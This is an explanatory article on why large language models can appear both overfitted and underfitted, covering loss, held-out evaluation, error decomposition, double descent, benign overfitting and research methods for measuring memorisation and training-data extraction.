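# Why large language models can look both overfitted and underfitted at once

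## How language models are trained, and where the puzzle comes from

A large language model is a neural network, a program containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers have described these models as both overfitted and underfitted, which seems contradictory. They call a model overfitted, or fitted too closely to its training text, because it can recite passages word for word, and underfitted, or not fitted closely enough, because it misses regularities in the text.

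GPT-2 was described as both overfitted and underfitted within two years. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it as a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The technical paper on the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), described four versions of increasing size and reported that all of them "still underfit WebText". WebText was the training collection, slightly over 8 million documents gathered by following links from Reddit.

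Radford and colleagues had two reasons for saying that GPT-2 underfit WebText. First, they had kept 5% of WebText out of training to test the models on, and the models' predictions on this held-out text were still improving when training stopped. Second, the models performed about as well on the held-out text as on the training text, and performance on both improved together as the models grew. They offered this second comparison as a check on whether their results came from memorisation. A model that mainly stored its training text should predict that text much better than text outside the training set, and GPT-2 did not.

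But the comparison is between averages over millions of documents, which a few hundred stored passages would hardly change. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for such passages by having the largest GPT-2 model generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of a word). GPT-2 generated a third of the samples without any starting text. It generated another third the same way, but with much more randomness in the first 20 tokens so that the openings varied. For the rest, the team gave it five to ten tokens of web text to continue.

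Most of what a model generates is not stored text, so the team needed a way to pick out samples that might be. Choosing the samples to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability worked badly, because many were repetitive text ("I love you. I love you...") that GPT-2 rated as probable without having copied it from anywhere. It worked better to compare GPT-2's rating with a second measure, either the rating from a smaller version of GPT-2 or how well the sample could be compressed by zlib, an ordinary file-compression program that handles repetition well but contains no web pages. A sample that GPT-2 rated as highly probable but zlib could barely compress was a good candidate for stored text.

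The team ranked the samples by six such measures in all. Three ways of generating and six ways of ranking make 18 combinations, and the researchers took 100 of the top 1,000 samples from each. They searched the web for exact matches to these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI's researchers then checked the candidates against the original training data. These checks identified 604 different memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. In the best combination (web openings, ranked with zlib), 67 of the 100 candidates were memorised.

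Much of the recovered text appears all over the web, such as news headlines and software licences. But the researchers also recovered less common text, including private individuals' contact details and a long random identifier that appeared in only one training document. They extended another sample into a complete file of 1,450 lines of source code. The random strings are the clearest evidence of memorisation in the study, because a model could not work them out from patterns in other text.

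All this is a tiny share of the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) puts the verified portion at about 0.00001%. Even if all 604 samples counted at full length, they would total only about 155,000 tokens out of 40 gigabytes of text. The percentage is a loose lower bound, since the team inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples. Recitation also continued after GPT-2. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 97.5% of a book near-verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

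Models that recite text have also failed short problems designed to be trivial for people. On the 100 such questions in *BrainBench* (2026), the Claude models answered 74–80% correctly and the GPT-5.4 models 70–74%. GPT-2 was far more uneven. Carlini and colleagues found that, given a suitable opening, it continued pi correctly for 824 digits, while Radford and colleagues reported that it correctly answered 4.1% of a set of short factual questions.

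### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text as tokens from a vocabulary that its developers fix in advance. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters. The model keeps no separate copy of its training text, so whatever it retains from training, whether a rule of grammar or somebody's telephone number, has to be in the parameters.

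For any stretch of text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and, for simplicity, a vocabulary of only four words. The table below lists the probabilities from that example and adds a last column for the loss, which is the model's penalty in training if the word in that row is the actual next word.

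| Next word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(p)

A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss grows without limit as the right token's probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes add a lot to it. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, but researchers usually report the average per token. They often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between eight equally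 likely tokens.

Training lowers the loss in many small steps, using a procedure called gradient descent. At each step, the developers run the network on a batch of text and compute the loss. They then calculate, for each parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and shift all the parameters a little in the helpful direction. If "all" was the right word in the example and the adjustments raise its probability from 0.44 to 0.60, the loss on that token falls from 0.82 to 0.51. The text already contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything, which makes it practical to train on millions of documents. This first and by far largest stage of training is called pre-training.

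The formula does not take into account how the model raised the probability. A model can learn to expect "all" after "So long and thanks for" by storing that phrase in its parameters or by learning something about how English phrases of thanks continue, and the loss falls by the same amount either way. Carlini and colleagues note that, taken literally, the training task is best solved by memorising the continuation of every opening in the training set. A model with limited parameters cannot memorise every continuation in a huge training set.

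### Held-out text and repeated passes

A model can reach a low loss on its training text by memorizing it, so developers also measure the loss on held-out text, such as the 5% of WebText that Radford and colleagues set aside. A model that has learned general patterns should do about as well on held-out text as on its training text, while one that has memorized specifics should do worse. Carlini and colleagues reported that GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its held-out loss at every model size. They took this to mean that GPT-2 did not overfit. Under the heading "Memorization Does Not Require Overfitting", they explained their 604 passages as exceptions to the average, individual training examples on which the loss was abnormally low.

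The usefulness of comparing training loss with held-out loss depends on how many epochs, or complete passes through the training text, the model was trained for. Carlini and colleagues learned from GPT-2's developers that it was trained for about 12 epochs, whereas they describe large models as often being trained for only one. In a single pass, the developers compute the loss on each passage before they have adjusted any parameter to it. Unless the passage has a duplicate elsewhere in the data, it is as new to the model as held-out text. The two losses therefore come out nearly equal, and researchers can learn little from comparing them about what the model can recite after the adjustment. To find that out, they have to measure the loss on the old passages again or try to extract them.

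Repeated passes also affect how to interpret the extraction study's most striking result, the recovery of text that appeared in just one document, because a model can process text from a single document many times. The best case was a random 87-character string that occurred 10 times within its document, so over 12 epochs GPT-2 would have processed it roughly 120 times.

Carlini and colleagues also examined how many repetitions it takes for a model to memorize text, using a document that listed many Reddit links, some of them dozens or hundreds of times. They gave GPT-2 the beginning that these links share and had it generate 10,000 continuations. The largest version produced every link in their sample that occurred at least 33 times in the document, and 33 occurrences amounted to about 400 exposures during training. It produced none of the links that occurred 17 times or fewer. The 345-million-parameter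 version reproduced some of the links, and the smallest version reproduced none.

Larger models therefore stored more of their training text. Radford and colleagues reported that larger models in the same family also predicted held-out text better. These two results are hard to reconcile if overfitting and underfitting are opposite ends of one scale.

### After pre-training

GPT-2 was only pre-trained. Such a model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. The models behind today's chatbots go through several later stages of training, together called post-training.

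The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this step as using the same next-token loss as pre-training, so only the text changes. The model learns to imitate the chosen responses instead of web text.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer is scored, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace human preference with a fixed rule that checks, for instance, whether the final number is right. *OLMo-Detect*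 lists this last method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Much of this later training concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Suppose an adult ticket costs 12 euros, a child's ticket costs half as much, and a model is asked what two adults and three children pay. If the model answers "42" at once, the network has to do all the arithmetic before it produces the first token of the answer. The model can instead write that two adults pay 24, that three children pay 18, and that the total is 42. Each written result becomes part of the text from which the network predicts the next token, so no single prediction has to solve the whole problem. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model that wrote long chains of thought before answering.

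The next-token loss corrects the model at every token of a given text, whereas a reward based only on the final number scores the answer as a whole. In the ticket problem, any answer that ends in 42 gets full marks, even if its working contains two errors that cancel out.

Developers now use many of these stages in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, lists pre-training, a second stage called midtraining and an extension to longer texts. The version that reasons in writing then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, capability gains increasingly come from post-training, but performance remains uneven, with models that excel in complex settings failing at counting objects.

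GPT-2's behavior had few possible causes, because all of it came from training on one task with one collection of text. When a current model recites a page, fails an easy puzzle or keeps repeating the same odd phrase, the cause may lie in any of half a dozen training stages, which do not all reward the same thing.

That leaves three questions. Can one model be overfitted and underfitted at the same time, or is one of the two descriptions mistaken? Which behaviours does training reinforce, first through the next-token loss and later through rewards? And what can we conclude about how well a model has learned when it recites a passage, fails a problem or produces a strange output?

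## What overfitting and underfitting mean, and how one model can show both

Overfitting and underfitting describe how three losses compare: the training loss, the held-out loss and the best attainable loss, which is the average loss a perfect predictor would have on new text from the same source.

The best attainable loss on new text is above zero, because nobody can fully predict how a text continues. Suppose the four probabilities in the "So long and thanks for" example were the true frequencies, so that "all" came next 44% of the time. A model that gave those probabilities would average a loss of 1.21 on new occurrences of the phrase, and no other model could do better. But a model could get close to zero on the training text by memorising which word followed the phrase in each document. A training loss well below the best attainable loss on new text is therefore a sign of memorisation.

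A model underfits when it fails to capture a regularity in its training data, so that even on the training text its loss is well above the best attainable. It overfits when fitting particulars of the training data worsens its predictions on new text from the same source. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar textbook view, in which an underfitted model has a large error on its training data, while an overfitted one has a small error there and a large error on new data.

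The generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. It can grow without making the model worse at predicting new text, though many people call any large gap overfitting. For example, if the training loss falls from 2.00 to 1.00 while the held-out loss stays at 2.00, the model has stored something about its training text and predicts new text as well as before. The closer fit has made the model worse only if the held-out loss rises, say to 2.30. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, note that theorists traditionally describe some models as overfitted even though they predict new data well, because their training error is even lower.

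### Three sources of error

A model's held-out loss can exceed the best attainable loss for different reasons. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) gives a standard way of splitting the excess:

held-out loss − best attainable loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the loss that remains, however much data the model gets, because its architecture cannot express a better predictor. Estimation error arises when there is too little data to identify the best predictor, so the one with the lowest training loss is not the one with the lowest loss on new text. Optimisation error arises when training does not find the predictor with the lowest training loss.

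Suppose the best attainable loss on new text is 1.90, and the best model the architecture can express would reach 1.95. The model with the lowest possible training loss would reach 2.30 on new text, and the model that training produced reaches 2.05. The approximation error is then 0.05, the estimation error 0.35 and the optimisation error −0.25, which add up to the trained model's excess of 0.15 over the best attainable loss. The optimisation error is negative because training stopped before the model had fitted every detail of its training data. Developers often do this on purpose and call it early stopping. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures optimisation error on the training data instead, where it cannot be negative.

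Approximation error leads to underfitting, as does an optimiser that stops far too soon, while estimation error leads to overfitting. Since the parts add up, one model can have all of them. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula with a similar split. It predicts the lowest held-out loss L during training for a model with N parameters and D different training examples, where T is the total number of examples it processes, counting repeats:

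L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

E is the lowest attainable loss, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The other letters are constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to measured losses. The terms of h represent undercapacity (too few parameters), undertraining (too few examples processed) and overfitting (too little unique data). As h grows, the loss rises from E towards L₀.

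They fitted the formula to small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. At the centre of the range they tested (3.2 million parameters and about 25 passes over the data), the three terms were 0.094, 0.100 and 0.112, so undercapacity and overfitting contributed about equally. Bryant and Liu explain that a small model can show both because memorising a few examples takes less capacity than representing everything the examples were drawn from.

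This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula assumes the three terms from the start. In the TinyStories fit, the term labelled overfitting also hardly depends on model size. Ten times the parameters would raise it by about 8%, whereas ten times the data would cut it by two thirds.

Statisticians have an older pair of terms, bias and variance. If the same kind of model is trained many times on different samples of data, bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right one, and variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. A straight line fitted to points from a curve has high bias because it misses the bend whatever the sample. Variance is high for a winding curve that passes through all of ten noisy points, since ten other points would give a quite different curve. The expected squared error on new data is the sum of the unavoidable noise,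 the variance and the square of the bias.

Bias resembles approximation error and variance resembles estimation error, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that the terms are not interchangeable. Approximation error depends on the best model the architecture can express, while bias depends on the average of the models training produces. Textbooks usually present bias and variance as a trade-off in which a more flexible model has less bias and more variance. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer because some models have little of either. One of his examples is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models.

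In language models too, reducing overfitting does not have to increase underfitting, as it would if the two were opposite ends of one scale. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that ensembles of four models had held-out losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than those of larger single models trained on the same corpus. Averaging removes some of the scatter between training runs without making the individual models less flexible.

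### Averages and slices

All these losses are averages over many tokens, and a model can fit one kind of text much more closely than another. A slice is a kind of text or task that researchers measure the fit on separately. The table below describes an invented corpus with three slices.

| Slice | Share of tokens | Training loss | Held-out loss | Best attainable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 98.9% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
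| Duplicated passages | 1.0% | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tokens that complete an inference | 0.1% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| All tokens | 100% | 1.9815 | 2.001 | 1.9985 |

The duplicated passages might be software licences found on thousands of web pages. The held-out loss in that row would then be the loss on similar licences that are not in the training data. A token that completes an inference might be the total at the end of a worked sum, which a reader can predict only by doing the sum. The average training loss is 0.989 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 3.00 = 1.9815, and the same calculation gives 2.001 for the held-out text.

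The gap between the averages is 0.0195, or about 1%, much smaller than the 10% that Carlini and colleagues reported for GPT-2. The average held-out loss is only 0.0025 above the best attainable average. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model had memorised almost nothing and had almost nothing left to learn.

The model performs very differently on the individual slices. A loss of 0.05 means that it typically gives the right token a probability of 95%. Sampling from the model's probabilities will reproduce a duplicated 50-token passage about 8% of the time, but the chance for a comparable new passage is less than one in 10⁴³. On the tokens that complete an inference, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 5%, although 61% is attainable.

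This model has memorised the duplicated passages and underfits another slice. It does not strictly overfit the passages, because its loss on comparable new text is as low as it can be. If storing the licences instead made the model insert their wording into other licences, and this raised the held-out loss on the licence slice to 2.40, the model would overfit that slice and still underfit the other. Its average held-out loss would rise only from 2.001 to 2.005.

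### Memorisation without overfitting

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tested whether memorisation begins only once a model overfits. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and for this test they made repeated passes over about 103 million tokens. They took overfitting to begin at the first pass after which perplexity on held-out text rose. Larger models had generally memorised more of the training text before that point, so overfitting could not fully explain why they memorised faster.

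However, their measure of memorisation is loose. They counted a training token as memorised if the model's most probable guess was correct. A model that correctly predicts "York" after "New" is counted as having memorised the token, even though it would make the same guess in text it wasn't trained on. Larger models are better at such guesses, which could explain some of the difference before overfitting. This is unlikely to explain the team's other main result, that larger models needed fewer passes to get 90% of the training tokens right, because language models do not come close to 90% on ordinary new text.

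Tirumala and colleagues also trained models once on a batch of held-out text and then returned to the usual training data. The share of tokens in the batch that the models guessed correctly fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models. In many of these experiments, perplexity on the batch kept rising after that share had settled. The models still ranked the right tokens first about as often, but gave them less and less probability. Counting correct answers and measuring loss can therefore give different impressions of the same model.

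Developers of large models have often avoided overfitting by training on most of their data only once. Every batch is then new to the model, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on that batch will on average also lower the loss on other text from the same source. Patterns shared by many passages affect the parameters repeatedly, while details unique to one passage affect them only once. On a second pass, the parameters already reflect each passage, and the optimiser can lower the training loss further by fitting those details more closely. The same happens within a single pass when the corpus contains many copies of a passage.

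*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) provides evidence that training for one pass over the data leaves little overfitting to prevent. The researchers trained models for one pass with different amounts of dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. Models trained without dropout did better on language modelling, grammar, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

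When developers repeat scarce data many times, ordinary overfitting returns. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 passes reached its lowest held-out loss, 4.015, after pass 16, and the loss then rose for the rest of training. The model had only about a fortieth of the data that a widely used rule recommends for its size. Larger models reach this turning point sooner. According to *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, the best number of passes fell from 21 for the smallest model tested to 6 for the largest.

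A model's held-out loss can rise without the model getting worse at everything. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) studied models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds, and found that their accuracy on tasks typically declined much later than the held-out loss began to rise. One likely reason is that a model can become overconfident, which greatly increases the loss on its mistakes, while its top-ranked answers stay the same.

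### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the textbook picture, the error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to overfit. Belkin and colleagues found that the error can fall a second time, a pattern they named double descent. In one experiment, they trained a simple classifier on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. It computed random, fixed features of each image, and training adjusted only their weights.

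As the number of features grew, the error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each training image. This was the interpolation threshold, where the classifier could first fit every training image exactly, but it was useless on new images. With still more features, the error fell again, below its earlier low.

At the threshold, the classifier has barely enough features to fit the training data, so it may need large weights that partly cancel out, and its predictions swing sharply between the training examples. With many more features, many combinations of weights fit the data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues used the combination with the smallest weights, which tends to give smoother predictions. In a demonstration with ten data points, the overall size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

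Double descent probably explains little about language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because early stopping and the usual training methods prevent it. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) confirms the effect in models with fixed features but finds it much less obvious in neural networks, which change their features during training. It adds that in one set of digit-recognising networks, the second fall in error coincided with a change in how the networks were initialised and may have been an artefact.

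Double descent shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new data well. Theorists call this benign overfitting when the training data contain errors or noise. Wilson recounts how Zhang and colleagues drew attention to it in 2016 with image-recognition networks that could fit completely random labels. The same kind of network recognised new images well when trained on the correct labels, so being able to memorise random labels did not prevent it from learning real patterns.

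Wilson reproduces this behaviour with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a coefficient. His polynomial goes up to x¹⁵⁰, enough to fit almost any set of points, but its loss includes a penalty of γʲ·wⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of each power xʲ. Because γ is greater than 1, higher powers are penalised more. If the points lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial still uses high powers to pass through them. Wilson argues that large neural networks are similarly biased toward simple solutions.

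Benign overfitting is the mildest case. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes it from tempered overfitting, where fitting the noise clearly hurts predictions but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where predictions are wrong everywhere except on the training examples. Theorists understand the benign case best in linear regression. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) explains that in this setting it depends on the data varying in many more directions than there are examples. The model can then spread the noise so thinly over these directions that it barely affects a new prediction.

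Large language models usually do not fit their whole training text perfectly, so these results do not apply to them directly. The duplicated passages in the invented corpus are a closer match, because the model there fits a small part of its data almost exactly without making its other predictions worse. Whether real models store passages this harmlessly is an empirical question that the theory of linear regression cannot settle.

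### Hard cases

A model has to memorise some facts because it cannot derive them from a rule, such as the fact that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. Memorising this is not overfitting, because it lowers the loss on new text about the country as well as on the training text. Memorising a private telephone number that occurs in one document lowers only the training loss, since new text will hardly ever contain the number. Even then, the model overfits only if storing the number makes other predictions worse, for instance by causing the model to complete other people's numbers with the same digits.

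A memorised error is harder to classify, because the loss measures agreement with text, not with the truth. If a false belief is as common in new text as in the training data, a model that repeats it has a low loss on both and counts as well fitted. But if duplication has made the error more common in the training data, the model can overfit to it. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and 90% of new texts give this year while 10% give 1923. Copies of one faulty page have raised the share of 1923 to 60% in the training data. A model that matches the training frequencies has an average loss of 0.88 on the year in new text, where 0.33 is attainable. This model has overfitted, and removing the copies would help.

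Strictly, neither "overfitting" nor "underfitting" applies when a model fails on problems unlike any in its training data. The standard definitions assume, as Belkin and colleagues do, that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A model trained only on sums of two- and three-digit numbers might get new sums of that size right but fail on sums of twenty-digit numbers. Its training loss and held-out loss would both be low. This is a failure under distribution shift, where the test problems come from a different source than the training problems. The model may have learned a method that works only for short numbers, but nothing in its training data favored a more general one.

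The same wrong answers would be underfitting if the training data had included many twenty-digit sums. Researchers need to know what was in the training data to tell the two apart, and for most commercial models only the developer knows that.

### Whether the terms still suit language models

One could object that overfitting and underfitting belong to an earlier kind of machine learning, in which researchers trained a model for one task by making many passes over a small dataset. In a single pass over a huge corpus, the training loss and the held-out loss are nearly equal, whatever the model has memorised. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on human writing. People also judge a chatbot by how it handles requests of every kind, and developers have no single source of these to sample for a held-out test.

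Ranade and Sahai add the more general difficulty that an error is "good" or "bad" only relative to some baseline. They also construct a case in which a low training error is the wrong goal. A model that fits every training example exactly needs 500 examples to reach a certain error on new data, while the best of the linear models they consider needs about 15. With so few examples, any of these linear models that predicts new data well must have a higher training error than a model that always answers zero. Anyone who looked only at its training error would say that it underfits.

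Their deliberately artificial setting shows that training loss alone is not enough to diagnose underfitting, though they do not claim that language models behave this way. The broader objection is convincing for a language model as a whole, since one average over all its text hides too much. It is weaker for a single slice of that text, because researchers can choose a set of passages from the training data, find comparable new ones and measure the loss on both after training. In the invented corpus, they would find a loss of 0.05 on the duplicated passages and 2.00 on comparable new ones, but 3.00 on both sets of inference tokens.

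The best attainable loss on a slice is unknown, but it can't be higher than the loss of a better predictor. If another model reaches 0.60 on new inference tokens from the same source, the first model's 3.00 was not the best attainable loss, and that model underfits these tokens if its training data contained enough examples to learn from. Showing that a model does not underfit is harder, because when every available model has a loss of 3.00, the tokens may be unpredictable or the models may all have missed the same regularity.

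## Memorisation and how it is measured

A language model has memorised a passage from its training text if it has stored that specific passage, so that it can reproduce it or gives it an abnormally high probability. The duplicated passages in the invented corpus are an example. With real models, researchers have to decide how high a probability counts as abnormal. Extraction means getting a memorised passage out of a model by prompting it, and a model may have memorised far more than researchers can extract.

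### Completing a passage from its opening

In the most common test, researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). The model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so each passage gets the same yes-or-no result every time. Developers often publish such results when they release a model.

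The completion test works only for people who already have the training text. The team that studied GPT-2 at first worked without the training text, generating text freely and looking for matches afterwards. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the completion test as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and attacks like the one on GPT-2 as a loose lower bound.

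The upper bound is approximate and can be too high or too low. It can be too low because greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model produces quite often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Llama 1 13B, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model trained on the novel. The model fails the test because its greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, but with ordinary random sampling it would produce the exact wording 14.3% of the time.

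### The probability of producing a passage

A model's probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At 0.90 per token, this drops to 0.5%. But people can sample from a model many times, and the chance of getting the passage at least once in n samples is

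1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the passage at 0.90 per token, that chance is about 40% in 100 samples. The table extends the calculation to other values.

| Probability per token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Chance of at least one copy in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | almost 100% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 99.97% | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 40% | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 0.14% | about 210,000 |

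Researchers can find p without drawing these samples. They run the network once over the known passage and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each token. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

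The result also depends on the sampling method. Cooper and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting. If any token of the passage falls outside those 40, the whole passage has a probability of zero, however well the model predicts the rest.

### Leaving a passage out of training

A model can assign a high probability to a passage without having stored it. Any good model continues "one, two, three, four" with "five", whether or not a particular counting rhyme was in its training data. The most direct way to measure a passage's effect is to train a second model on the same data without that passage and compare the two models' losses on it. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation.

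Suppose the loss on the rhyme is 0.10 per token when the rhyme is in the training data and 0.12 when it is not. The model can then predict the rhyme almost as well from other text. If the loss on a private letter is 0.10 with the letter in the training data and 2.50 without it, nearly all of the model's success on the letter comes from having trained on it.

Retraining a large model for every passage takes too much compute, so in practice this measure is for small models. It can also miss memorisation of duplicated passages. If a passage appears on a thousand web pages and the researchers leave out one, the model can still learn it from the other 999. The measured difference would be close to zero even if the model recited the passage perfectly.

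### Storage in bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by treating a model as a file compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and a passage with probability p then takes up about −log₂ p bits. The researchers compare this with the bits needed under a reference model, which stands for what anyone could predict from general patterns. They count the saving as memorisation:

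memorised bits = log₂(p under the model ÷ p under the reference)

If the reference does better than the model, the count is zero. In the invented corpus, a reference with a loss of 2.00 per token would need 144 bits for a 50-token duplicated passage, while the model that had stored it needs fewer than 4, so the model has memorised about 141 bits. The comparison is meant to exclude text that a model can work out. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model might produce by doing the multiplication. They also note that counterfactual memorisation is a special case of their measure, in which the reference is another model of the same family.

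Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small models with GPT-2's architecture on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings share no patterns, so anything a model learned about a particular string had to be memorised. The models stored small collections completely. With larger collections, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

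Other experiments have given quite different figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, which they obtained with invented facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues and arrived at about 0.8 bits.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model. It adds that the true capacity may be higher, because training was short and the measure ignores strings that the adapter had only partly learned.

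All of these experiments measure what a particular training run stored, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a constant that applies to every model. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold roughly 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, or 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 0.002 bits of storage per token. Such a model cannot have memorised more than a small fraction of its training data, even if the estimate, which comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, is several times too low.

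A model with too little capacity to store everything can still have room to store some books whole. At a loss of 2.00 per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 290,000 bits, which would fill about 80,000 parameters, or a hundred-thousandth of the model.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Memorisation increased with model size and decreased with dataset size. They also observed double descent. Held-out loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity in bits, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can't store every passage has to use what the passages have in common. This is a clearer case of double descent than most in language models, though it comes from small models trained on the same text many times.

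The table compares the four measures.

| Measure | What researchers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact completion | The passage and the model's output | Misses passages if the most probable continuation differs slightly |
| Probability of the passage | The passage and the model's token probabilities | A high value may only mean that the text is predictable |
| Loss with and without the passage | A second training run | Very expensive, and remaining copies hide the effect |
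| Bits stored | Token probabilities and a reference model | The result depends on the choice of reference |

### What raises memorisation

Carlini and others followed their work on GPT-2 with a broader study of memorisation. In their book study, Cooper and colleagues draw on it for the claim that memorisation depends on the number of copies in the training data, model size and prompt length. Their own results mostly agree with it.

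GPT-2 reproduced links only if they occurred often enough in its training data. In the book study, the seven largest models all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, although four different companies had trained them. Both regions contain famous quotations that are widely repeated online.

The effect of size is clearest within one family of models. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues tested overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 2. They could extract 240 passages from the 7-billion-parameter version, 535 from the 13-billion version and 4,324 from the 70-billion version. Larger models do not memorise more of every book, however. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, is hardly memorised by any model. The share of it that can be extracted with a probability of at least 50% is larger for Pythia 12B, one of a family of openly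 documented research models, than for Llama 3.1 70B (0.26% of the book against 0.12%).

Size does not explain the differences between developers either. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also tended to have memorised more than older ones of similar size. Some developers may have trained on more copies of the books or made more passes over the data, but the book study cannot separate these causes.

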